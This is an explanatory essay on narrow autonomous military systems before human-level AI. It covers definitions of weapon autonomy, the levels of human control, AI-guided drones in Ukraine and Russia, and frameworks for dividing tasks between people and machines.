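# Military use of narrow autonomous systems before human-level AI

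## What are narrow autonomous systems, and what period is meant?

Narrow autonomous systems are machines that carry out one military task, or a few related ones, without a person directing every step. Examples include a missile that homes in on a ship, a gun that fires at incoming rockets on its own, and a small drone that can follow a chosen truck and fly into it. These machines cannot perform tasks outside this range. The drone's software, for example, cannot work out why the truck is there.

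Armed forces already field narrow autonomous systems in large numbers, but no armed force has a machine with the general competence of a soldier or a commander. The interim period is the time during which armed forces use narrow autonomous systems but not human-level general AI.

### Automation, autonomy and intelligence

Debates about these weapons often conflate automation, autonomy and intelligence. An automated machine follows a fixed procedure once someone starts it, as a dishwasher does. An autonomous machine adjusts its actions to what its sensors detect, without checking with a person. Intelligence, in the loose sense common among computer scientists, is the ability to perform tasks that people do with their brains.

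Automation and autonomy are hard to tell apart. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, raised this problem in a study for the Pentagon, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In JASON's view, "autonomy" can mean either freedom of will, including the capacity to set one's own goals, or the much more prosaic ability to follow possibly complex rules in response to possibly complex sensor input. Weapons at the time could only follow rules. JASON judged them not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals, and thought that the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" might add to public confusion about the difference.

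Intelligence and autonomy vary independently. A landmine explodes without anyone's approval but has no intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had great skill at chess but no power to act on anything else.

The term "AI" is also ambiguous. Ilachinski (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, noted that academic researchers and the Pentagon did not agree on what it means. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, would drop the term from military debates as far as possible. They point out that software that guides a drone through its last seconds of flight, software that controls a swarm, and decision-support systems (software that proposes or ranks targets or plans but leaves the decision to people) each have different weaknesses, so an objection to one often doesn't apply to another. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask what task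 a system performs before asking how intelligent it is.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapon systems. The most widely used one comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes the 2012 wording as widely used in the international debate. The 2023 version changed "human operator" to "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the change minor because the Directive elsewhere defines an operator as a person.

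Selecting the target is the key part of the definition. Destroying a vehicle with a drone involves four tasks: finding the vehicle, choosing it as the target, tracking it as it moves, and steering the drone into it. Engineers can automate each task separately. Automatic target recognition does the finding, by detecting and classifying possible targets in sensor data. Terminal guidance steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. In every row of the table below, software does the tracking and the final steering, but the rows differ in whether a person or software finds and chooses the target.

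| How the drone operates | Finding | Choosing | Place of the person | Class under the Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot searches by video and marks a truck | Pilot | Pilot | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Software proposes a truck, and a person must approve the attack | Software | Person | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Software picks a truck, and a person watches and can call off the attack | Software | Software | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
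| Software picks a truck, and nobody can call off the attack | Software | Software | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

All four cases could involve the same aircraft and much of the same software. Autonomy therefore describes individual functions and the mode in which a crew runs them, so calling the whole drone "autonomous" explains very little.

Under the Directive, an operator counts as choosing the target only if they pick a single target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. If the operator specifies only a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model in a certain valley, the machine selects the targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

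The Directive is more lenient about "fire and forget" missiles, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile attacks what its seeker finds when it switches on. The Directive treats it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen target will be within the seeker's reach at that moment. If a crew fired the same missile into a crowded stretch of sea, the semi-autonomous label would fit poorly. A weapon's classification can therefore depend on how people use it.

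The three phrases about the loop are common shorthand, though the Directive's glossary has no entries for them. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the machine, which matches the Directive's "operator-supervised" class. With a human out of the loop, the machine completes the engagement and nobody can intervene. A weapon can also change from one arrangement to another. Jamming is radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot or blocks satellite navigation. If a supervisor loses the link and the drone carries on with its attack, the person is out of the loop, whatever the designers intended.

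A person "in the loop" may also give little thought to what the weapon does. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the phrase used to imply hands-on remote control but increasingly covers arrangements in which a person presses a "go" button with minimal insight into what the weapon is doing or why. The table would put both kinds of control in the same class.

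### Narrow AI and human-level general AI

A narrow AI system performs one task or a small set of tasks and cannot apply its skill to others. A human-level general AI system can do most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as a capable person.

Target recognition shows what narrowness means in practice. JASON described how engineers train a model on many pictures of targets and of other things, and how the training procedure finds the boundary between the two. Engineers can retrain the model to recognize new kinds of target, often by changing only the last few layers of the network. This is far less work than the older method of coding each target by hand. But people have to adapt the model, and one trained to recognize tanks does not learn to plan routes on its own.

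Definitions of narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary in the literature. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), in slides for a study of AI, considered only narrow AI, which it defined as computer systems that perform tasks such as perceiving, learning, classifying and reasoning. This definition sets no limit on how many tasks one system may perform. JASON used AGI to mean machines that can perform any task a human might do, while *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A machine could meet the human-level definition given above without meeting either of these definitions of AGI.

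### Where the idea of an interim period comes from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared it for a nanotechnology conference. The paper is mainly about molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products, and copies of themselves, from the molecules up. Gubrud feared that states with such machines could multiply their arsenals within days and would feel pressure to act before their rivals did. He thought advanced AI could lead to the same dangers.

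Gubrud defined human-level AI as systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in work ranging from running a mine to flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud thought this mattered militarily because people, more than materials or technology, limit the scale of war. They tire, make mistakes, and resist when governments herd them into senseless wars. He wrote that computers already replaced brains in many lines of work, but that there had never been a general replacement for the brain. He expected advances in computing power to provide one within a few decades.

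Gubrud's paper used the term "AGI" before the book that its current use seems to come from. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that his colleague Shane Legg proposed the term in about 2002 as a title for that book, and that someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him only some years later. Goertzel knows of no earlier use. Gubrud's definition also implies a period before the general replacement for human intelligence arrives, but he didn't name that period and said little about it because his worry was about its end.

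Twenty years later the Pentagon asked JASON the question in almost those terms. In its statement of work, the Pentagon observed that existing intelligent machines did reasonably well in structured, narrow settings but were not very robust in the open, uncertain environments that matter most to armed forces. It concluded that robust and versatile machines would require a science of general intelligence, and asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had come. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." Progress had been enormous, but it continued one domain at a time.

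JASON then wrote that no element of the "Third Offset", the Pentagon's strategy at the time for keeping a lead over major rivals, depended on future advances in AGI. Those elements included learning systems with faster-than-human reactions, joint decision-making by people and machines, and networked autonomous weapons. JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest and give significant support to AI that augments people. JASON's report is the first of these texts to state plainly that armed forces could get much of what they wanted from narrow systems. Its value as evidence is limited because JASON's briefings were unclassified, came largely from academics, and did not cover weapons under development.

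*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018), a report for the non-profit research organisation CNA, drew a similar distinction between the risks of general and narrow AI. It argued that fears of AI ending the world assume general AI, whereas every application at the time was narrow, with machines performing specific tasks for specific purposes. Narrow systems can still cause civilian casualties and friendly fire, which CNA traced to causes such as overconfident operators and test procedures that cannot evaluate AI. CNA urged governments to discuss the two cases separately because their risks and timelines differ. It also argued that no weapon is fully autonomous, because people decide on the rules of engagement, training, testing and target planning long before anything fires, so "out of the loop" describes only the last stage of the process.

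CNA held that general AI was "still many decades away—if it is possible at all". That forecast is now in dispute. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that claims of AGI are increasingly common, although those who make them disagree on what it is. Defence institutions have started to plan around the possibility, and in September 2025 the research organisation RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. This attention doesn't show when general AI will arrive, but it weakens one of CNA's two reasons for keeping the subjects apart, the difference in timelines. The other reason still holds, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier kills the same people however far away general AI is.

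### Harm without a human-level machine

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons can seriously damage international stability without superhuman AI, so this danger rests on fewer assumptions about future technology than the danger from AGI. Their claim makes the interim period worth studying for its own sake. They write "superhuman", but the weapons they describe also fall well short of human-level general AI.

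The argument deliberately assumes, in favor of these weapons' defenders, that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. They still replace soldiers, and a government that loses fewer of its own people suffers less political damage from starting a war, so it may start more of them. Wars of aggression against weak opponents then meet less opposition at home, and equally matched states have more small clashes, any of which could grow. This effect gets stronger as the weapons improve, so better engineering does not help.

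While CNA was concerned with weapons that go wrong, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe harm from weapons that work. They argue from historical parallels rather than measurements, and how far casualties restrain governments is open to question. The more modest claim, that machines can do serious harm without general intelligence, hardly needs their argument, since landmines have long done such harm.

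### Blurred edges

Nobody can say exactly when the interim period began. JASON wrote in 2017 that weapons with varying degrees of autonomy already existed in every domain of warfare, while CNA (2017) placed the armed forces "on the cusp" of a revolution in which increasingly autonomous weapons would do the fighting. Both statements are defensible because weapons gained autonomy one function at a time. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can wait over an area before it attacks. It can find and destroy radars whose positions were unknown at launch, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues call it the main operational weapon of its type until about 2015. Homing missiles and mines are older still. The Directive classes some of these missiles as semi-autonomous and does not cover mines. The period is also hard to date because governments and manufacturers are often vague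 about whether anyone has used a weapon's autonomous mode in combat.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is harder to define, because there is no agreed test for general AI. JASON observed that each success of ordinary AI shifts the boundary. A 1997 New York Times article said that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. A computer won in 2016, but JASON did not consider this a breakthrough in general machine cognition. JASON proposed its own test, based on a picture of a street scene with an accordion player, and said that no machine of the time could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's bag. General-purpose models, which are large models usable for many tasks though not necessarily at human level in all of them, now routinely discuss such pictures, but few people take that as proof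 of general intelligence.

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expects AI to keep advancing through a messy series of small improvements that blurs the line between narrow AI and AGI. Gubrud guessed in 1997 that machines would develop through unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, becoming better than people at some things and worse at others. Goertzel doubts that any real intelligence is totally general. If they are right, there may be no particular day on which a human-level machine arrives. Even if there were, a laboratory could have such a machine years before any armed force used it, and militaries would keep flying the cheap drones they already had in the meantime.

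## Which autonomous weapons are in use, and what do they decide?

For decades, some armed forces have had weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. These older weapons respond to a narrow range of things, such as noise in the water, radar signals, or objects flying fast towards a ship. The AI drones in the war in Ukraine work from camera images of ordinary things like trucks. For nearly all of these drones, a person picks the target and software steers only the last part of the flight. A few seem to pick the target as well, but the evidence comes almost entirely from manufacturers and governments at war.

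### Older weapons

The German and US navies first used torpedoes that homed on sound in 1943. The crew released the torpedo where they believed an enemy vessel was, and it steered towards any propeller noise it picked up, whether or not the noise came from an enemy.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980. The crew switches it to automatic and sets the directions in which it may fire. Its radar then searches for approaching objects, its software calculates from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and the gun fires at those that do. Someone on board can stop it, but an incoming missile leaves only seconds to do so.

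Aegis, which links the radars and missiles of a warship, and Patriot, a land-based missile battery, defend larger areas. Depending on the mode, either people approve each launch or the system launches at whatever meets criteria the crew set beforehand, while the crew supervises. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, at least 30 countries had deployed defences with supervised autonomous modes by 2015, mainly because people react too slowly to a mass of incoming missiles. Both systems have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

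The crew launching a Harpy chooses only an area and the kinds of radar to attack. The munition circles the area until it detects a matching signal, then dives at the source. Nobody can recall the original version after launch.

By the Pentagon's definition, autonomous weapons are old. Yet Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts that fully autonomous weapons did not exist. The interviewees had in mind a single drone that navigates a crowded battlefield and detects, selects and strikes targets there. That is much harder than finding a military radar by its transmissions, because a parked army truck looks a lot like other parked trucks.

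### What AI does in Ukraine's drones

The most detailed public account of Ukraine's side is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. Most of what they described dates from 2024. AI had taken over single functions by then, but people still decided whether to attack.

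Ukrainian companies often sell these functions as a module, a small computer with software and sometimes a camera, which fits many kinds of drone. One company, The Fourth Law, showed CSIS how its module works with an FPV (first-person-view) drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The pilot finds a moving truck and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck and the software takes control. One algorithm tracks the truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. The module provides only terminal guidance, since the pilot found and chose the truck.

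Other modules also help find targets. TAF Industries, a Ukrainian manufacturer, fits its Kolibri 10 drone with software called AURA AI, which draws rectangles around possible targets, including some the pilot might have missed. The drone homes in only after the operator confirms the attack, the company says in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. Another company, ZIR System, has trained its software to identify infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. Pilots using these modules still choose the target, but partly from what the software has pointed out.

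Once a drone's software has locked on to a target, the drone can continue the attack even if the pilot loses contact. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes an example from November 2025 in Salon. An operator selected what was probably a Russian tank, and the Ukrainian FPV drone flew the last stage alone and struck it after interference had disrupted the link.

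Some long-range drones, such as the Lyutyi that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of their route by themselves, but a person mostly controls the final approach. People also make many of the decisions before take-off, so the drone decides very little, even on a flight of more than a thousand kilometres. One Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he does not know. It describes the target and sets out the mission minute by minute.

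Terminal guidance has also spread to air defence. Ukraine and Russia both field interceptor drones that can lock on to a flying target and pursue it. When Ukrainian interceptors are used against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia first obtained from Iran, an operator locks on to the target and the interceptor then closes in by itself. Euromaidan Press reports that gun turrets with automatic aiming are also becoming more practical. The Fourth Law hopes eventually to place sentry drones in front of a trench, where they would watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming drones. This would be close to what Phalanx does for a ship, but it was the last of five planned stages when the company described the plan to CSIS.

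### How many there are

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. McAuliffe wrote in 2026 that there was no reliable estimate of how many drones on the battlefield had autonomous functions, though reports suggested a small percentage of the millions that both sides had deployed.

The newest official figure comes from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, which reported a tenfold rise in hits with AI terminal guidance in 2026 (RBC-Ukraine, *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, 2026). The rise has no published baseline, so the number of hits could be large or small. Some of the growth probably comes from a larger supply of drones. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) cites ministry figures that put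 deliveries of all drones at almost 3.7 times the level of a year earlier.

Brave1 and the defence ministry also ran a trial of guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. Because the target was set, the trial mostly tested steering and gives little evidence of whether the software could choose well among several vehicles, some of them civilian. Press coverage nevertheless credited the drones with finding the target. RBC-Ukraine's headline translates as "The drone itself finds and destroys the target", and Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* says the drones "detect and acquire" the vehicle.

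The growth is real but hard to measure, and it is mostly in terminal guidance. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, still described the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war as far from autonomous and judged most FPV drones to be only as effective as their pilots. Many units had instead connected the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt.

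### Russia's V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia appears to have gone further in leaving the choice of target to software. Its V2U attack drone reportedly entered service in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer designed to run AI software. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian military intelligence believes that the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain and that it can select targets on its own. McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 had no external communications system. If that is right, nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch.

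A missing radio doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The computer is even weaker evidence. Quantum Systems, a drone company with roots in Germany, uses the same line of Nvidia computer in reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine, and it told CSIS that it keeps human operators in the loop. Russia has also used the computer for more limited jobs. UNITED24 Media describes a Shahed variant in which it works like a missile's seeker on the final approach. Some of the Gerans, Russia's own version of the Shahed, also carry a seeker, but McAuliffe notes that a person first selects the target. Investigators need to see the software to know whether it chose a target.

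On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account is the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that its software chose the exact target by itself once it was close. The target was most likely the propane tanks, since the software's training covered such tanks.

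The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there before reaching the propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It therefore killed three people whom neither its operators nor its software had specifically picked out, though an explosion among the tanks could well have killed them too.

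Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times report, explains why the investigators think nobody was flying the drone. The drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so the experts could examine it. They say they found terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognize and attack. The code is the important finding because it bears on the choice of target and not just on the steering.

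Almost all of these claims come from one side in the war. Nvidia independently confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but this shows only what hardware the drones carried. The Times photographed computers from two other drones, and its report does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, and that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with it. Ukraine says the experiments over Zaporizhzhia began in May. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the drones had targeted petrol stations and military recruitment centres, but it is unclear why Russia picked these for its tests.

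Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the station, the drone would be semi-autonomous under the US Directive, because people chose the station and the software picked only the aim point. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it, because people had specified only a place and a type of object. McAuliffe takes a middle position, calling the strike a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. The same drone and software would clearly be autonomous if sent to look for propane tanks anywhere in a city. The two cases differ only in the size of the search area, and wreckage is unlikely to show how large an area the operators intended.

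### Earlier and disputed claims

Five years earlier, there were already claims that a machine had hunted people by itself. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel added that users had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without a data link to an operator.

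The panel did not say that an autonomous robot had killed someone, although news outlets presented this as perhaps the first time that had happened. It mentioned piloted and autonomous aircraft together, attributed no particular death to a Kargu-2, and offered no evidence of which mode any Kargu-2 had flown in. STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone can select and attack a target unless an operator tells it to. The Libyan case therefore shows that someone used the Kargu-2 in a war, but not that the drone chose a target itself.

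In a more direct claim, published in June 2026, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters against Russian positions between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. They flew for about ten minutes to a designated area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". By his account in SOFX, onboard AI then found and attacked targets with no link to a pilot and no video. According to Tom's Hardware, people later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy said it was a test and that Ukraine never used the method more widely.

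Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says this would be, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat, leaving the Libyan claim aside. Confirmation looks unlikely. McAuliffe points to reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their targets at all. Kokhanovskyy himself said that everything found in the area would be dead. When the aim is to hit whatever is there, it is hard to tell afterwards how much the software chose.

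The most senior Ukrainian source for such a weapon is Mykhailo Fedorov, who spoke to the New York Times in July 2026, soon after losing his post as defence minister. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he also has some interest in the drone's reputation, because he named it among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector. He gave no date for the strikes, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

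The people who build these drones tend to be more cautious. A National Guard drone developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and he expected more use within 18 months. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons. He described a compromise in which an operator guides the drone to the right area and the drone then searches on its own. He argued that over a 200-kilometre flight, an error could turn the drone against friendly troops or civilians. That compromise resembles what Ukrainian investigators think happened in Zaporizhzhia, except that the operators there seem to have programmed the route in advance.

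### The United States, Israel and China

All three countries have older types of autonomous weapons, but much less is known about any newer ones. The US has the defensive systems described above and the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, whose sensors are meant to distinguish the ship that the crew assigned as its target from others nearby. Steckler found that US forces mostly use AI in narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need a lot of attention from pilots.

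The Pentagon plans to spend $1 billion on 200,000 drones by 2027, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. The size of a drone purchase is a poor measure of autonomy, because people may fly every drone in it manually.

Israeli weapons differ in how much they leave to an operator. The Trophy system, mounted on tanks, detects incoming rockets and fires at them automatically because a crew would have no time to react. The manufacturer of the Harpy later built a related munition, the Harop, with a camera and an operator who can select the target and break off the attack. Newer weapons are therefore not always more autonomous. The camera lets the Harop's operator attack targets that emit no radar signal, which the original Harpy could not do.

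China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and later exhibited its own munition, the ASN-301, which looks very similar. Outsiders mostly have to guess what China's newer drones decide. Analysts learned about Russia's V2U from wreckage, but China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its opponents have had little wreckage to examine.

### Swarms

In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that communicate and adapt to one another without a person directing each of them. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely, so they were not a swarm. The six or so drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack probably weren't a swarm either. If none of them transmitted, as Ukrainian investigators say, they could not have coordinated by radio.

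Drones have coordinated in tests since at least 2016, when US Navy jets released 103 small unarmed drones, called Perdix, that flew in formation and adjusted to one another. Combat use is more recent and involves fewer drones. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike. This is a modest form of coordination, and the account does not establish that the drones chose the target.

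CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarming in Ukraine and no fully developed swarm, which it expected would require substantial advances in AI, communications and real-time decision-making. The Kyiv Independent reports that Britain has since signed a deal with Ukraine to use battlefield data to develop AI swarms.

### Who does what in eight systems

The table covers older weapons and drones from the war in Ukraine. Its last column shows who is the main source for each row. "Software" can mean anything from simple signal matching to a neural network.

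| System | Navigation | Detection | Target choice | Final approach | Who can stop it | Whose word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | None, fixed to the ship | Software | Software, among approaching objects | Software aims the gun | Crew | Long public record |
| Harpy, original form | Software | Software | Software, by type of radar within an area | Software | Nobody after launch | Maker |
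| FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Pilot, if the link holds | Maker, via CSIS |
| Kolibri 10 with AURA AI | Pilot | Software and pilot | Pilot confirms | Software | Pilot before confirming, unclear afterwards | Maker, via UA.News |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | Operator | Operator | Operator | Software | Unclear after the lock | Ukrainian sources, via RBC-Ukraine |
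| Lyutyi long-range drone | Partly software | Analysts, before launch | People, before launch | Mainly operator | Operator, if the link holds | An operator and industry sources, via CSIS |
| V2U, late-2025 variant | Software | Software | Software | Software | Nobody after launch | Ukrainian analysis of wreckage |
| Molniya drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike | Software, on a programmed course | Software | People chose the station, software the tanks | Software | Nobody after launch | Ukrainian officials and experts |

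## Which military tasks do machines do better than people?

In most of the AI drones used in Ukraine, a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. Researchers had described the reasons for such a division long before anyone built these drones. Machines do best at structured tasks, where success is clearly defined and the necessary information is available. Steering into a marked truck meets both conditions, but judging whether the truck is worth destroying usually doesn't.

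### What makes a task structured

A structured task has a clear goal, few kinds of object, stable rules and plenty of past examples. Sensors can detect what matters, and errors show up quickly. Chess has all of these features, but military tasks have them to very different degrees.

Guiding a drone into a truck has most of the features of a task that machines do well. The goal is to hit the vehicle the pilot marked, so the software has to follow only one object. The camera shows the truck many times a second. If the drone drifts left, the truck moves right in the picture, and the software corrects the drone's course. Engineers have plenty of truck footage to train the software on, and the physics of flight does not change.

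Quick feedback helps engineers as well as the drone. When a drone misses a truck, the failure is obvious, and engineers can use it to improve the software. But if someone wrongly judged that the truck was carrying ammunition, the mistake may never be discovered, because the strike destroys the evidence.

Training examples are useful only if they resemble the task the machine will do. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Ukrainian companies retrain freely available models on battlefield images, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Images from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may be useless for training an FPV drone that flies close to the ground. A country with a huge archive of images can therefore still lack the ones it needs for a particular drone.

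The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that war often provides the conditions in which commercial AI developed: abundant data, constant practice and companies that obey the law. War, he argues, is confusing and rare, and nobody reliably enforces its rules. This seems right about war as a whole but too sweeping about particular tasks. In Ukraine, drones attack vehicles every day, so companies that build guidance software get plenty of practice.

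### Three accounts of who should do what

The oldest of the three accounts comes from air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up a list of 11 statements about what people and machines do better. They thought people were better at:

- noticing very faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- remembering large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part
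- reasoning from particular cases to general rules
- exercising judgment

They thought machines were better at:

- responding quickly, with smooth and precise force
- repeating routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- calculating and deducing
- doing many things at once

The group admitted that it could not foresee what machines would later do, and parts of the list are out of date. Software can now recognize many patterns, for example. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) pointed out that researchers still cited the list sixty years after it appeared, and defended it as a simple theory of automation in which people hand over a function when a machine does it better.

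Critics have objected that a machine rarely just replaces a person. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automation changes the work left for people and creates new strengths and weaknesses. Others thought comparing people with machines was paradoxical, because engineers can probably build a machine to do any task that someone can describe exactly, which leaves people only the tasks that nobody can describe. Fitts accepted something close to this in 1962, when he wrote that if engineers could not build a machine to match a person at some function, this showed that psychologists did not yet understand the function.

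Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, put more weight on uncertainty. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, extended an older scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen into a ladder with four rungs:

- **Skill** is quick, practised control, such as keeping an aircraft level.
- **Rules** are stored procedures, such as the checklist a pilot follows when a fire light comes on.
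- **Knowledge** is reasoning about a situation that no procedure fits. Her example is the airline captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and chose to land on the Hudson River.
- **Expertise** adds fast, intuitive judgment when uncertainty is greatest.

Cummings thought skill-based tasks were the easiest to automate, given the right sensors, followed by rule-based tasks. A task can also become harder to automate when its surroundings change. Navigation is fairly simple for a drone, which has good maps and few obstacles, but it involves far more uncertainty for a driverless car, which has to guess where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist will be in a few seconds.

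In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay split a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable when attacking a tank. They argue that recent AI has made prediction much easier but cannot supply judgment.

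A machine can still act alone if people settle the judgment in advance and the data are good. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine these two conditions as follows:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment settled in advance | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
| Judgment difficult | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy |

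Griselda, a Ukrainian system, fits the lower left cell. It transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out the important details. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human labour by 99 percent, which is his own estimate. Drone operators can then check the information by sending drones to the places it flags.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the lower right cell to be common in war. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important to armed forces. But their table doesn't show how many decisions fall into each cell. An army could automate thousands of steering and sorting tasks and leave all the difficult judgments to a few people.

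### A missile and a man with a shovel

Suppose a missile is flying towards a warship. By Fitts's list, a machine should handle the defence, because it requires rapid calculation, a quick response and perhaps several engagements at once. On Cummings's ladder, tracking the missile and aiming the gun are skills, while the decision to fire can follow a rule based on the object's speed and course. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the radar data are good and the crew has made the judgment beforehand that anything approaching the ship in this way is a target.

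That judgment holds only for the conditions in which the crew made it. The rule works well in an empty stretch of sea but is dangerous near a busy air route. In all three accounts, a person therefore decides whether to switch on the automatic mode.

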